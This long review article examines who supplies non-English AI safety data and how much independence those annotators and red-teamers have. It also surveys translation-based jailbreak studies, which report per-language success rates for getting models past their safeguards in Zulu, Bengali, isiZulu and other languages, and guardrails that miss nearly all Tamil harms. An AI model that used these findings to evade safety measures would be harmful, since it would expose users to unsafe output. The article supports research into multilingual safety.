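# The independence of annotators and red-teamers who supply non-English AI safety data

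## Who supplies non-English safety data and what independence means

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them to refuse some requests and to answer others with care. This training requires safety data, which consists of labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts or answers. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. For safety data in other languages, developers depend on speakers who work as annotators or red-teamers. An annotator assigns labels to text or images, such as "safe", "unsafe" or a type of harm. A red-teamer tries to make a model produce harmful output, so that someone can record the failure.

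Someone other than the speakers who supply the data usually pays for this work and sets its terms. The funder provides the money, and the commissioner, which may be a company, an agency or a research team, orders the data and sets the task. Sometimes one body does both. How much freedom this leaves the speakers is far from settled, as is whether that freedom affects which harms they record.

### How developers use safety data

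Developers train a model on prompts paired with good answers, including refusals, and test it on prompts it has not seen, counting the failures. They also use safety data to build guardrail models, separate models that classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents one dataset for all of these purposes, in ten African languages and English. A commercial language model, Grok 3, wrote about 500 short scenarios for each language's home country, then two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario, all in English. Native speakers checked that the scenarios were realistic and labelled the prompts. Google's translation service translated everything into the African languages, and reviewers corrected the result. Training Tiny Aya Earth, a small existing model, on the data raised its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in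 the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. F1 penalises both missed harms and false alarms. But the test prompts were made the same way as the training prompts, so the gain shows that the model learned this team's notion of harm. A harm missing from the training set was probably missing from the test as well.

Speakers of a language can recognise some harms that other people miss. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", a Southeast Asian insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly adopted Western ways. AI models are a doubtful substitute for these speakers. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, argue that AI judges and AI-written training text are likely to be worst in the languages that already have the fewest resources. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found that models were unreliable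 at labelling identity-based hate speech and could justify wrong labels convincingly, but the models it tested included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. In AfriGuard, newer commercial models were generally good at telling safe from unsafe, but none reached 60% at identifying which of ten types of harm a prompt contained.

A rival approach does not use speakers of most languages. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters, machine-translated its training data into 13 well-supported languages, and relied on the guardrail model to apply what it learned to the other 87. That may work for requests for weapon-making instructions, which are much the same in every language, but it is hard to see how it could work for an insult that exists in only one of those 87.

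### Four kinds of supplier

Unpaid community members built much of the early multilingual material. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a collection of general instruction-following data, drew on 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. Peppin and colleagues, who work at Cohere, the company behind the project, recall sending gifts to thank committed volunteers but finding no way to ship them to Somalia or Yemen. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Researchers who label their own data are in a similar position to these volunteers. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the authors did all the annotation themselves.

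Other speakers belong to research communities and are paid for their work. More than half of AfriGuard's authors are members of Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. The team paid its annotators above the average daily wage in their countries, had them sign consent forms and thanked 30 annotators and translators by name. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), researchers hired 50 students in Southeast Asia for similar work at 18 US dollars an hour after a trial round, and also paid those who failed the trial.

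Contest and workshop participants usually work for hours or days rather than months. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming contest in late 2024 with 54 experts from nine countries in person and more than 300 people online. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, one of several aims of the scoring system was to reward prompts that worked in a single turn, because those are easier to convert into automated tests.

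Workers at outsourcing firms may never deal with the commissioner. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes one such firm, Sama, which provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyans doing AI training and moderation remain underpaid and that a Data Labelers Association is organising them. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. These accounts are evidence about pay and treatment, but only weak evidence about which harms the workers would have recorded if they had been free to choose.

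One project can use more than one kind of supplier. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several Asian locales, a vendor supplied nine native speakers, and nine Korean-speaking research partners labelled the Korean material and became co-authors.

### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call many of these languages "low-resource", but the label obscures large differences between them. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found it applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers and found that the term covers political standing, people and devices, data and tools, and a community's say in what gets built. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) objects to applying the term to languages as large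 as Bengali without a defined scale.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, more usefully distinguish between shortages of data, evaluation and institutions. A language can have any of these shortages, however many speakers it has, and Bengali shows how much the three can differ within one language.

Bengali has about 242 million native speakers but accounts for under 0.5% of the world's web content, according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026). The paper puts the ratio of English to Bengali training text at about 67 to 1, but this figure compares two different collections, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

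Evaluation scarcity means a lack of tests made for the language. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) searched twelve English safety collections, 80,587 prompts in all, for Bengali harm terms such as *hundi*, an informal money-transfer network that launderers use, and found one occurrence. They also list active Bengali research on mathematics, speech and dialect, so the gap is specific to safety work. That gap is now narrowing. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) published a safety test of 2,366 prompts in six written forms of Bengali, and *BanglaShield* (2026) followed within months.

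Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research groups, annotation capacity and community representation. Bengali is somewhere in the middle. BanglaVeilGuard came from a university in Dhaka, and Mustafa and Wu count Bengali among the languages where dedicated investment has produced tests written by native speakers, while Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa have almost none. Roy and Roy still attribute the shortage of Bengali data to funding and institutional priorities. Their explanation is plausible, but they compiled other people's figures and did not test it.

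A shortage of local institutions probably limits annotators' independence more than any other shortage. A developer can ease a data shortage by buying or translating text, but if no local organization can pay annotators or publish their findings, speakers of the language either work on an outsider's terms or do not take part.

### From funder to release

In an invented coastal town, people call families whose grandparents arrived by boat "ferry people." The phrase is literally harmless, but in the town it means that these families do not belong and ought to go back. A teenager asks a chatbot for a funny school poem about the ferry people, and it writes one. This is a local harm, one that depends on the norms, history or politics of a place and that general lists of harms may miss. Any of eight decisions can keep the phrase from reaching a model's safeguards.

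Funders decide which languages and subjects to pay for. Mustafa and Wu note that AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund. If no call for proposals covers a language, its phrases are left out of the data because no one is asked about them.

The commissioner also sets the topic and the method. IMDA's 2024 contest was about biased stereotypes, so a red-teamer from the town could have used the phrase. The organisers then changed the topic to data leakage, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), and the phrase would have been useless in that contest. The method matters as much. If a language model writes the scenarios, as in AfriGuard, and the expression wasn't in its training data, the scenarios will leave it out, and speakers who check them will find nothing wrong.

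Annotators and red-teamers choose from a fixed list of harm categories, also called a taxonomy. AfriGuard took its ten categories from an English-language test, the usage policies of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the advice and writings of two experts on AI ethics in Africa. A category for hatred based on race or religion might not cover hatred of the ferry people, who may share both with their neighbours. IMDA went further in 2024 by drawing up its categories with the red-teamers. Indian participants added caste and South Koreans added physical appearance, neither of which was on the common list. But each country had to settle on a handful of priorities, which were unlikely to include an insult from one town.

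Annotation instructions can keep the phrase out of the label even when a category fits it. AfriGuard's annotators had to choose the "most apparent" harm in each prompt. If the teenager also asked for a classmate's home address, they would label the prompt a privacy violation.

Recruitment determines who is there to notice a problem. SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators all studied at a top university with an English entrance requirement. Students from the capital may speak the language perfectly but never have heard of the ferry people. Mustafa and Wu point to a similar skew in AraSafe, an Arabic dataset with contributors in eight countries. About two-thirds of the contributors are from Egypt.

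If only one of three annotators grew up on the coast and she labels a prompt differently from the other two, a majority vote discards her label. Native speakers do disagree. Two who checked Bengali prompts for a study by Islam and colleagues agreed on harmfulness 95.1% of the time but on cultural authenticity only 51.7% of the time, mostly because they differed over whether English words mixed into Bengali counted as authentic.

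Filtering may remove annotators' correct judgments, or remove examples before annotators see them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes CultureGuard, a process in which a safety classifier screens machine-written examples before native speakers check them. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one AI model wrote the labels and a stronger one removed those it rated poor. A filter that interprets "ferry people" literally would flag an "unsafe" label as a mistake.

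Finally, the commissioner decides what to release. If a company keeps the file private, nobody in the town can check whether it contains the phrase, correct the label or reuse the work.

### Four freedoms

The annotator's own knowledge determines the outcome of only one of these steps, labelling, unless the commissioner involves her in the others. Independence therefore covers more than labelling without pressure. It consists of four freedoms: to choose which harms to record, to judge them, to refuse or leave the work, and to control or publish the results.

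Good pay does not give annotators every kind of independence. The 32 graduate annotators for *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guardrail model for Southeast Asia, earned 18 dollars an hour and could opt out if the material made them uncomfortable. But each was given 100 existing samples per language to review, and an annotator who thought the worst local harm was missing could not add it in that task.

Working unpaid does not guarantee the freedom to leave either. For example, a doctoral student might label harmful text without pay for her supervisor's project. No contract requires her to stay, but she needs the authorship and the reference, and she may be the only speaker of her language on the team. Quitting could harm her more than it would harm a paid annotator from outside the team. She also cannot withdraw her labels once the dataset is public.

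Freedom of judgement is a matter of degree. The Pluralis annotators could answer "unsure" to record a doubt, but they had to consult written standards in borderline cases. Such standards make labels consistent but shift some of the judging to whoever wrote them. Nigatu and colleagues quote a clear example of control of results from outside safety work. Researchers had recorded 24 hours of speech in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members told them that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, and the researchers kept 3.46 hours.

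### Two expectations

Many critics expect sponsors to steer the data, which sponsors can do without censoring anything by choosing the languages, the harm categories and the guide for hard cases. Mustafa and Wu find that most multilingual safety tests still rely on harm categories of Western origin, and that the resulting gaps affect the communities least involved in the design. Nigatu and colleagues warn that adding languages without regard to what communities need can turn into exploitative data collection. The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) is a call for multinational companies to protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing. If sponsors do steer the data, then letting speakers choose the categories should change which harms turn up, even if the people and their pay stay the same. The caste category in IMDA's contest is limited evidence of this.

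Others might expect competence and money to matter more than independence. Peppin and colleagues name the cost of data from fluent speakers and unequal access to computing power among the main barriers, and call for long-term funding of annotation. They work for a developer, which has an interest in this diagnosis, but the costs are real. Professional translators for RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour. Careful work can also make up for scarce resources. Mustafa and Wu cite a hate-speech competition in which the best system scored 0.85 on Bodo, the least-resourced of four languages, and 0.81 on English. The organisers partly credited the quality of the Bodo dataset, whose annotators agreed with one another most. On this view, a well-paid, well-trained team would catch the ferry people whoever was paying, and an independent group without funds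 might never finish a dataset. However, agreement between annotators shows only that they applied the categories consistently, not that the categories covered the harms that mattered.

Existing projects rarely separate the two explanations. AfriGuard had African researchers, consent forms, decent pay and outside funding, and its categories came partly from AI companies' policies. If it missed a local harm, the cause could be any of these factors or the language model that wrote the scenarios.

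## Translation tests: how safety differs between languages

Most measurements of how safe models are outside English come from translation tests. Researchers translate harmful English requests, give a model both versions and count the harmful replies. Because the content stays the same, a difference in the count should come from the language.

### The first results, from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. ("Jailbreaking" a model means getting past its safeguards.) GPT-4 gave harmful replies to under 1% of the English originals. The paper became known for a 79% success rate in low-resource languages, but that figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages. Individually, the rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The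 79% figure therefore measures what an attacker could have achieved by trying all four languages, and is a much weaker guide to what a person who writes only Guarani would have encountered.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, instead had native speakers translate their prompts into nine languages. Their test, MultiJail, has 315 English prompts, 300 from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 0.95% of the prompts in English, 6% on average in the other languages and 12.7% in Bengali. GPT-4's Bengali rate is close to the 13.3% that Yong and colleagues had measured, although the requests and the method of translation were different. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28% of the Bengali prompts.

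On average, unsafe replies were more common in languages that are scarcer online. But Deng and colleagues class Swahili as low-resource and Thai as medium-resource, and ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies in Swahili was 8%, less than half its rate in Thai.

### What has changed since

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) found that simple translation mostly no longer worked as a jailbreak on the seven commercial models it tested. The tests used MultiJail prompts translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

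This result is weaker than it looks because only 47 prompts passed the researchers' check on translation quality, so each prompt moves a rate by about two percentage points. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low Kiswahili rates with an 83% rate from MultiJail, but Deng and colleagues got that rate by adding a malicious instruction to the prompts. The fair comparison is with the plain Swahili prompts, which produced a rate of 8%, so there was no large drop between the two studies.

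Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) provide better evidence of change in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They gave six models 200 plain harmful requests in ten languages. The gap between languages had nearly closed in the two big commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o's unsafe rate ranged from 3% to 8%, and Claude's ranged from 1.5% to 6%, with English among its two worst languages. The gap was still wide in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, whose unsafe rate was 6% in English and 54% in Bengali.

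AfriGuard's scores, published in October 2026, show the same split among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded ten models' replies to the English and African-language prompts on criteria that included how they handled safety and the quality of their language. The table gives the scores that Azime and colleagues reported for six of the ten models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
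|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score drops two points outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B's drops 44. The judge comes from the same model family as the top scorer, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. However, the judge doesn't seem to have inflated the scores of all OpenAI models, since GPT-OSS 20B is also OpenAI's and did badly. People who can't afford a commercial model, or who need a model that runs on modest hardware, are likely to use one from the lower half of the table.

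### Human translators and human testers

The quality of human work still affected results in 2026. In a second experiment, Marx and Dunaiski compared machine-translated conversations with conversations in which native speakers corrected the opening message and then wrote their own. The average rate of harmful outcomes rose from 60% with machine translation to 76% with native speakers. The increase was 20 percentage points in Afrikaans, 13 in isiZulu, 12 in isiXhosa and 1 in Kiswahili, which had only one tester.

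The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The machine-translated isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations produced more irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which gives this conclusion some support. But human testers also gained 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and this was more than they gained in isiXhosa or isiZulu. People's ability to adapt to a model's replies could therefore explain the whole improvement in those two languages.

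Success rates varied widely between individual testers, from 29% to 79% among the three who worked in isiZulu. That range is wider than the one between the five languages' averages. A commissioner who hired only one of these three could have concluded that models were fairly safe in isiZulu or that they were unsafe, depending on which tester they chose.

### Incidental non-assistance

A model can also look safe because it can't write the language. Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where the model gives no harmful help only because its reply is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. If someone asks in Wolof how to poison a neighbour's well and the model produces a few broken sentences about water, a test that only counts harmful replies will score this as a success, although the model may not have recognised any danger. If the developer then improves only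 the model's Wolof, the next version might answer the question.

In 2023 tests, two-thirds of GPT-4's replies to prompts in Hmong and Guarani were neither harmful nor refusals. Often the model only named the language or translated the request into English. The 29% attack success rate in Hmong is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4's safeguards worked in that language. Deng and colleagues found a starker case in Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training. It gave unsafe replies to 57% of prompts in English and 23% in Bengali, but 75% of its Bengali replies were invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model was safer in Bengali.

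The same problem may affect results that exclude invalid replies, such as those of Atil and colleagues. In their test, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models gave unsafe replies to 17% of Swahili requests and the larger one to 39.5%. The larger model may have worse safeguards in Swahili, or it may simply write better Swahili.

The difference between nonsense and a proper refusal also matters to users. A person who writes about suicide and gets nonsense back receives no harmful instructions but also no help, whereas a proper refusal can give a reason and point them to someone who can help. When Azime and colleagues trained two small models on AfriGuard data, the models shifted from failing to assist by accident towards actually refusing or redirecting. A count of harmful replies might not show this improvement at all.

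### Guardrails that cannot read the language

Guardrail models fail in the opposite direction, since a filter that can't read a language may let everything through. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrails on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard, an open guardrail, had an F1 score of 78.89 in Singlish and 2.32 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard scored 79.04 in Singlish and 83.26 in Tamil. A developer who compared the two only in Singlish would have found them about equally good and missed that WildGuard caught almost nothing in Tamil.

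Some well-known commercial products failed as badly. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 66.50 in Singlish and 0.57 in Tamil, and Google's Perspective API scored 37.80 and 1.03. Qwen3Guard scored well in Tamil, so the language can't be inherently too hard for a filter. The low scores probably reflect which languages the developers chose to support.

RabakBench is better at exposing missed harms than false alarms. Because 76.6% of its texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged every text would get an F1 score of about 87, higher than the average of any guardrail tested. The Tamil scores also depend on several automated steps. The researchers chose three AI models for their agreement with six fluent speakers on 50 examples, then used the models' majority vote to label the Singlish texts. GPT-4o mini translated the texts into Tamil, and the researchers kept the labels unchanged. Language professionals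 supplied 20 example translations per language and rated a sample of the results, but no Tamil speaker reassessed whether each text was harmful in Tamil.

### Can automatic transfer replace local suppliers?

If safety training carries over from one language to another by itself, developers have little need to recruit annotators in every language. *CREST*, the guardrail trained on 13 languages to cover 100, is the strongest evidence that it does. Its larger version averaged an F1 score of 86.3 on six safety tests in English. In eleven languages absent from its safety training, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, its averages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3.

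The researchers, who work at the company Repello AI, also tested whether training a model in a language works better than training it in a related one. In Assamese, a model trained only on Assamese scored 84.65 and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.91. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored 86.11 and the Sindhi-trained model scored 85.59. On these figures, a developer who paid for Assamese or Sindhi data would have gained almost nothing.

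But the Assamese data and test questions in this experiment were machine-translated from English, not supplied by Assamese speakers. The comparison shows that translating English examples into Assamese adds little once a model has the same examples in Hindi, but it doesn't test whether examples chosen and labelled by Assamese speakers would add anything. The figure of 100 languages may also mislead, since the main results cover 24.

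CREST did less well on some tests whose questions were not originally in English. The larger version scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, whose labels reflect local norms in South Asia, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, another natively collected set. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, the smaller version of CREST scored 69.4, and DuoGuard, a guardrail of the same size as the larger version, scored 76.6. The researchers treat the Cultural Kaleidoscope result as a sign of what machine translation misses.

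A developer can also have a chatbot produce its own multilingual safety data. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT expand a small set of English examples and translate them, then trained it on the result. They used no annotators in any of the nine languages, and its average unsafe rate on MultiJail outside English fell from 10% to 4%. In a smaller follow-up, however, accuracy on general tests fell from 47% to 35% when the training data consisted entirely of safety examples.

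There is contrary evidence from inside the models. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* looks at whether small open models represent harm in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili the way they do in English. The method starts from the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state after it reads a prompt. The researchers averaged these states over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r_E, is a direction that earlier work has linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference for each African language, r_L, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

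Retained share = 100 × (r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in, say, Hausa push the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. The share was under 10% in most combinations of model and language, and negative in some. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, at 27%.

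Each prompt came in a literal translation and in a version that native speakers had adapted to local life. Adapting the prompts had no consistent effect. In Qwen2.5, the share for Hausa went from 1% to −2%, while the share for Amharic went from −1% to 0.5%. The English signal was already nearly absent from the literal translations, which counts against the simple explanation that local wording defeats the safeguards. The researchers measured the models' internal states but did not check their answers. A model might refuse a Hausa request without using the English direction, and results from models of this size are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

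*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, finds evidence for and against transferring safety methods between languages. One study reports that several languages with safety training share a refusal direction. Another finds that, in low-resource languages, translating text into English and then checking it for toxicity usually works better than using a multilingual filter. But a team in Singapore found that naively translated training data made its filter worse. The reviewers judge that transfer methods remain poorly validated for African languages.

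Automatic transfer can probably replace much routine translation. The case for using it to replace people who know the local harms is far weaker, because nearly all the favourable results come from translated questions.

### What translated questions leave out

A translated test can contain only the harms in the original. MultiJail's prompts cover 18 safety issues, with labels from Anthropic's English-language collection. The native speakers who translated the prompts had to preserve the original meaning, and a second group checked samples of their work. That requirement is sensible for translation, but it left the translators, like SEA-Guard's annotators, unable to add a missing harm.

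A good score might therefore mean little in the town with the "ferry people" insult, because a model could refuse all 315 prompts in the town's language and still write the teenager's poem.

Carrying labels over from English to a translation can make the problem worse. Suppose an English dataset contains a harmless question about people waiting for a ferry, and its natural translation happens to be the town's insult. If the translation kept the label "safe", a guardrail that correctly flagged it would score lower than one that missed the insult.

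Starting from local text helps. RabakBench began with comments from Singaporean web forums, where Chua and colleagues found an expression about jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, the city's metro. Singlish speakers use it to vent frustration, but most guardrails flagged it as serious self-harm. The Tamil part of RabakBench, however, is translated from these same Singlish texts. It can test whether a guardrail recognises a Singlish insult in Tamil, but an insult that only Tamil speakers use would have to come from a Tamil speaker.

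AfriGuard goes further by including situations specific to each country, and its results by type of harm may point to problems beyond translation. Models often did worst on two broad categories, systematic risk and ethical risk. Azime and colleagues take this as support for consulting people in the region when drawing up categories. They may be right, but vague categories would also produce low scores, and the test can't separate errors caused by misunderstanding African concerns from errors caused by unclear category boundaries.

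Writing separate questions for each language would cover more local harms but make scores harder to compare. If Hausa speakers and Tamil speakers each wrote their own, a lower score in Hausa might only mean that the Hausa questions were harder. Translation keeps the questions equal by excluding harms specific to one language. That is a reasonable trade for measuring a gap between languages, but it makes translated tests a poor guide to which harms speakers would choose to record, because the people who wrote the English prompts decided which harms to include.

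## Experiments on instructions and pay

To learn whether working conditions affect which harms people record, researchers would have to change only the instructions, the pay or what the speakers know about the sponsor, and keep the speakers, the language and the model the same. A translation test instead changes the language and keeps the questions the same. No experiment found so far isolates the effect of working conditions in this way in a low-resource language. The nearest evidence comes from studies of AI agents, online workers who labelled tweets and telescope data, and professionals who make judgments for a paying client.

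### Instructions given to AI red-teamers

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text: its length, how specifically it names the risk, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the red-teamer's role, the method of evaluation, the format of reports, the limits on time and resources, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work.

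The researchers took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set in nine versions, targeting physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

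GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, wrote 100 attacks for each set. An automated procedure refined the attacks, and the researchers tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave a usable result. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
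|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for detail combine opposite patterns. As the instructions became narrower, success fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. The average rebounded at the narrow level only because success for psychological harm rose there from 16.0% to 22.7%. However, each narrower version also named a different harm. "Autonomy" became copyright loss, then the copying of a passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The researchers used only one specific harm for each kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the harm they picked.

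The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker, because the researchers did not vary these properties separately. Only the Anthropic and UK texts gave examples, and only the Meta and UK texts defined harm. Testing the effect of definitions therefore meant comparing two organisations' texts with three others that also differed in many other ways. When a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks, examples and definitions had a statistically significant effect only when the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five texts. Length had no significant effect when a commercial model was the only target.

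People might also react to definitions differently than models do. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal in a model, and GLM-4.7-Flash did refuse to write attacks when they turned on its reasoning. Human red-teamers haven't been trained to refuse, though they may find a definition confining.

The researchers also argue that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. This comparison holds only for the five open models. With a commercial model added as a sixth target, the factor for the choice of model is about 5.7, based on the study's figures.

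A success rate also doesn't measure the range of harms found. An attacker that gets 20 versions of the same racist joke from 100 attempts scores 20%, while one that gets the poem about the ferry people and 14 other distinct harms scores 15%, provided the judge recognises the poem as harmful. The study gives only a few examples of range. In one, the target model, kind of harm and level of detail stayed the same, but the Gray Swan text led the attacker to cast the model as a forum moderator searching for distressed users, and the Anthropic text led it to choose a therapist with a client in crisis.

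Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that participants weren't told to look for. This is hard to dispute, though it follows from logic as much as from their data. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They reached a related conclusion, that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context and particular users.

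The experiment could not test incentives, since AI agents work without pay. The instructions and attacks quoted in the paper are also all in English.

### Red-teaming a stereotype about oneself

The KAIST instructions came from a study with human red-teamers, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. The Korean word for such a university, *jibangdae*, combines "region" and "university", but people use it to imply that those who attend are inferior. Like "ferry people", it looks harmless to anyone who knows only its literal meaning.

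Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce this stereotype. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, including surveys and an interview, and could stop at any time without losing pay. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

Participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping after an interview. The chatbot added that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, though the prompt had suggested neither. Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have accepted, marking 27 cases in which a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it.

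These results show that people can turn experience of a local harm into working prompts. They can't establish whether insiders find more harms than outsiders, because no outsiders did the same task and the participants judged their own success. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That research is evidence that insiders judge the harmfulness of conversations differently, but not that they find more harms.

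Participants' distress and negative emotions rose sharply during the task. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant who failed at every attempt described the shame of trying to make a chatbot agree that a *jibangdae* student was inferior.

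Most participants nevertheless valued the experience. They took pride in their skill, became more critical of AI and felt they were protecting others like them. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the distress of reading insults to one's own group from the distress of reading insults in general. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a commissioner who skipped this screening might do more harm.

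### An invented example of pay per prompt

Kim and colleagues paid the same amount whether or not an attack worked. Suppose instead that a company pays a red-teamer in the ferry people's town $1 for each prompt its reviewers accept. If she writes generic prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, she can make six attempts an hour, and reviewers accept 60% of them:

6 × 0.60 × $1 = $3.60 an hour

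Prompts about local harms take her twice as long, and reviewers accept only 30%:

3 × 0.30 × $1 = $0.90 an hour

No rule stops her from recording local harms, but every hour she spends on them costs her $2.70. Reviewers who knew the town would help, but even if they accepted 60% of her local prompts, she would earn $1.80 an hour, half of what she earns from generic prompts.

A red-teamer paid a fixed $3.60 an hour loses no pay by working on local harms. The company bears the extra cost instead, spending $4 for each accepted local prompt and $1 for each generic one. If it rehires whoever had the most prompts accepted, red-teamers again have a reason to write generic ones.

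The effect of a quota depends on which prompts count toward it. If any accepted prompt counted, she could fill a quota of 18 in five hours with generic prompts, but would need 20 hours with local ones. If the company required three of the 18 to be about local harms, the batch would take her seven and a half hours. The company would get local prompts, but at $1 per prompt her earnings would fall to $2.40 an hour. Paying $4 for each local prompt would bring them back to $3.60. Someone would still have to decide which prompts counted as local, and reviewers who had never heard of the ferry people might decide badly.

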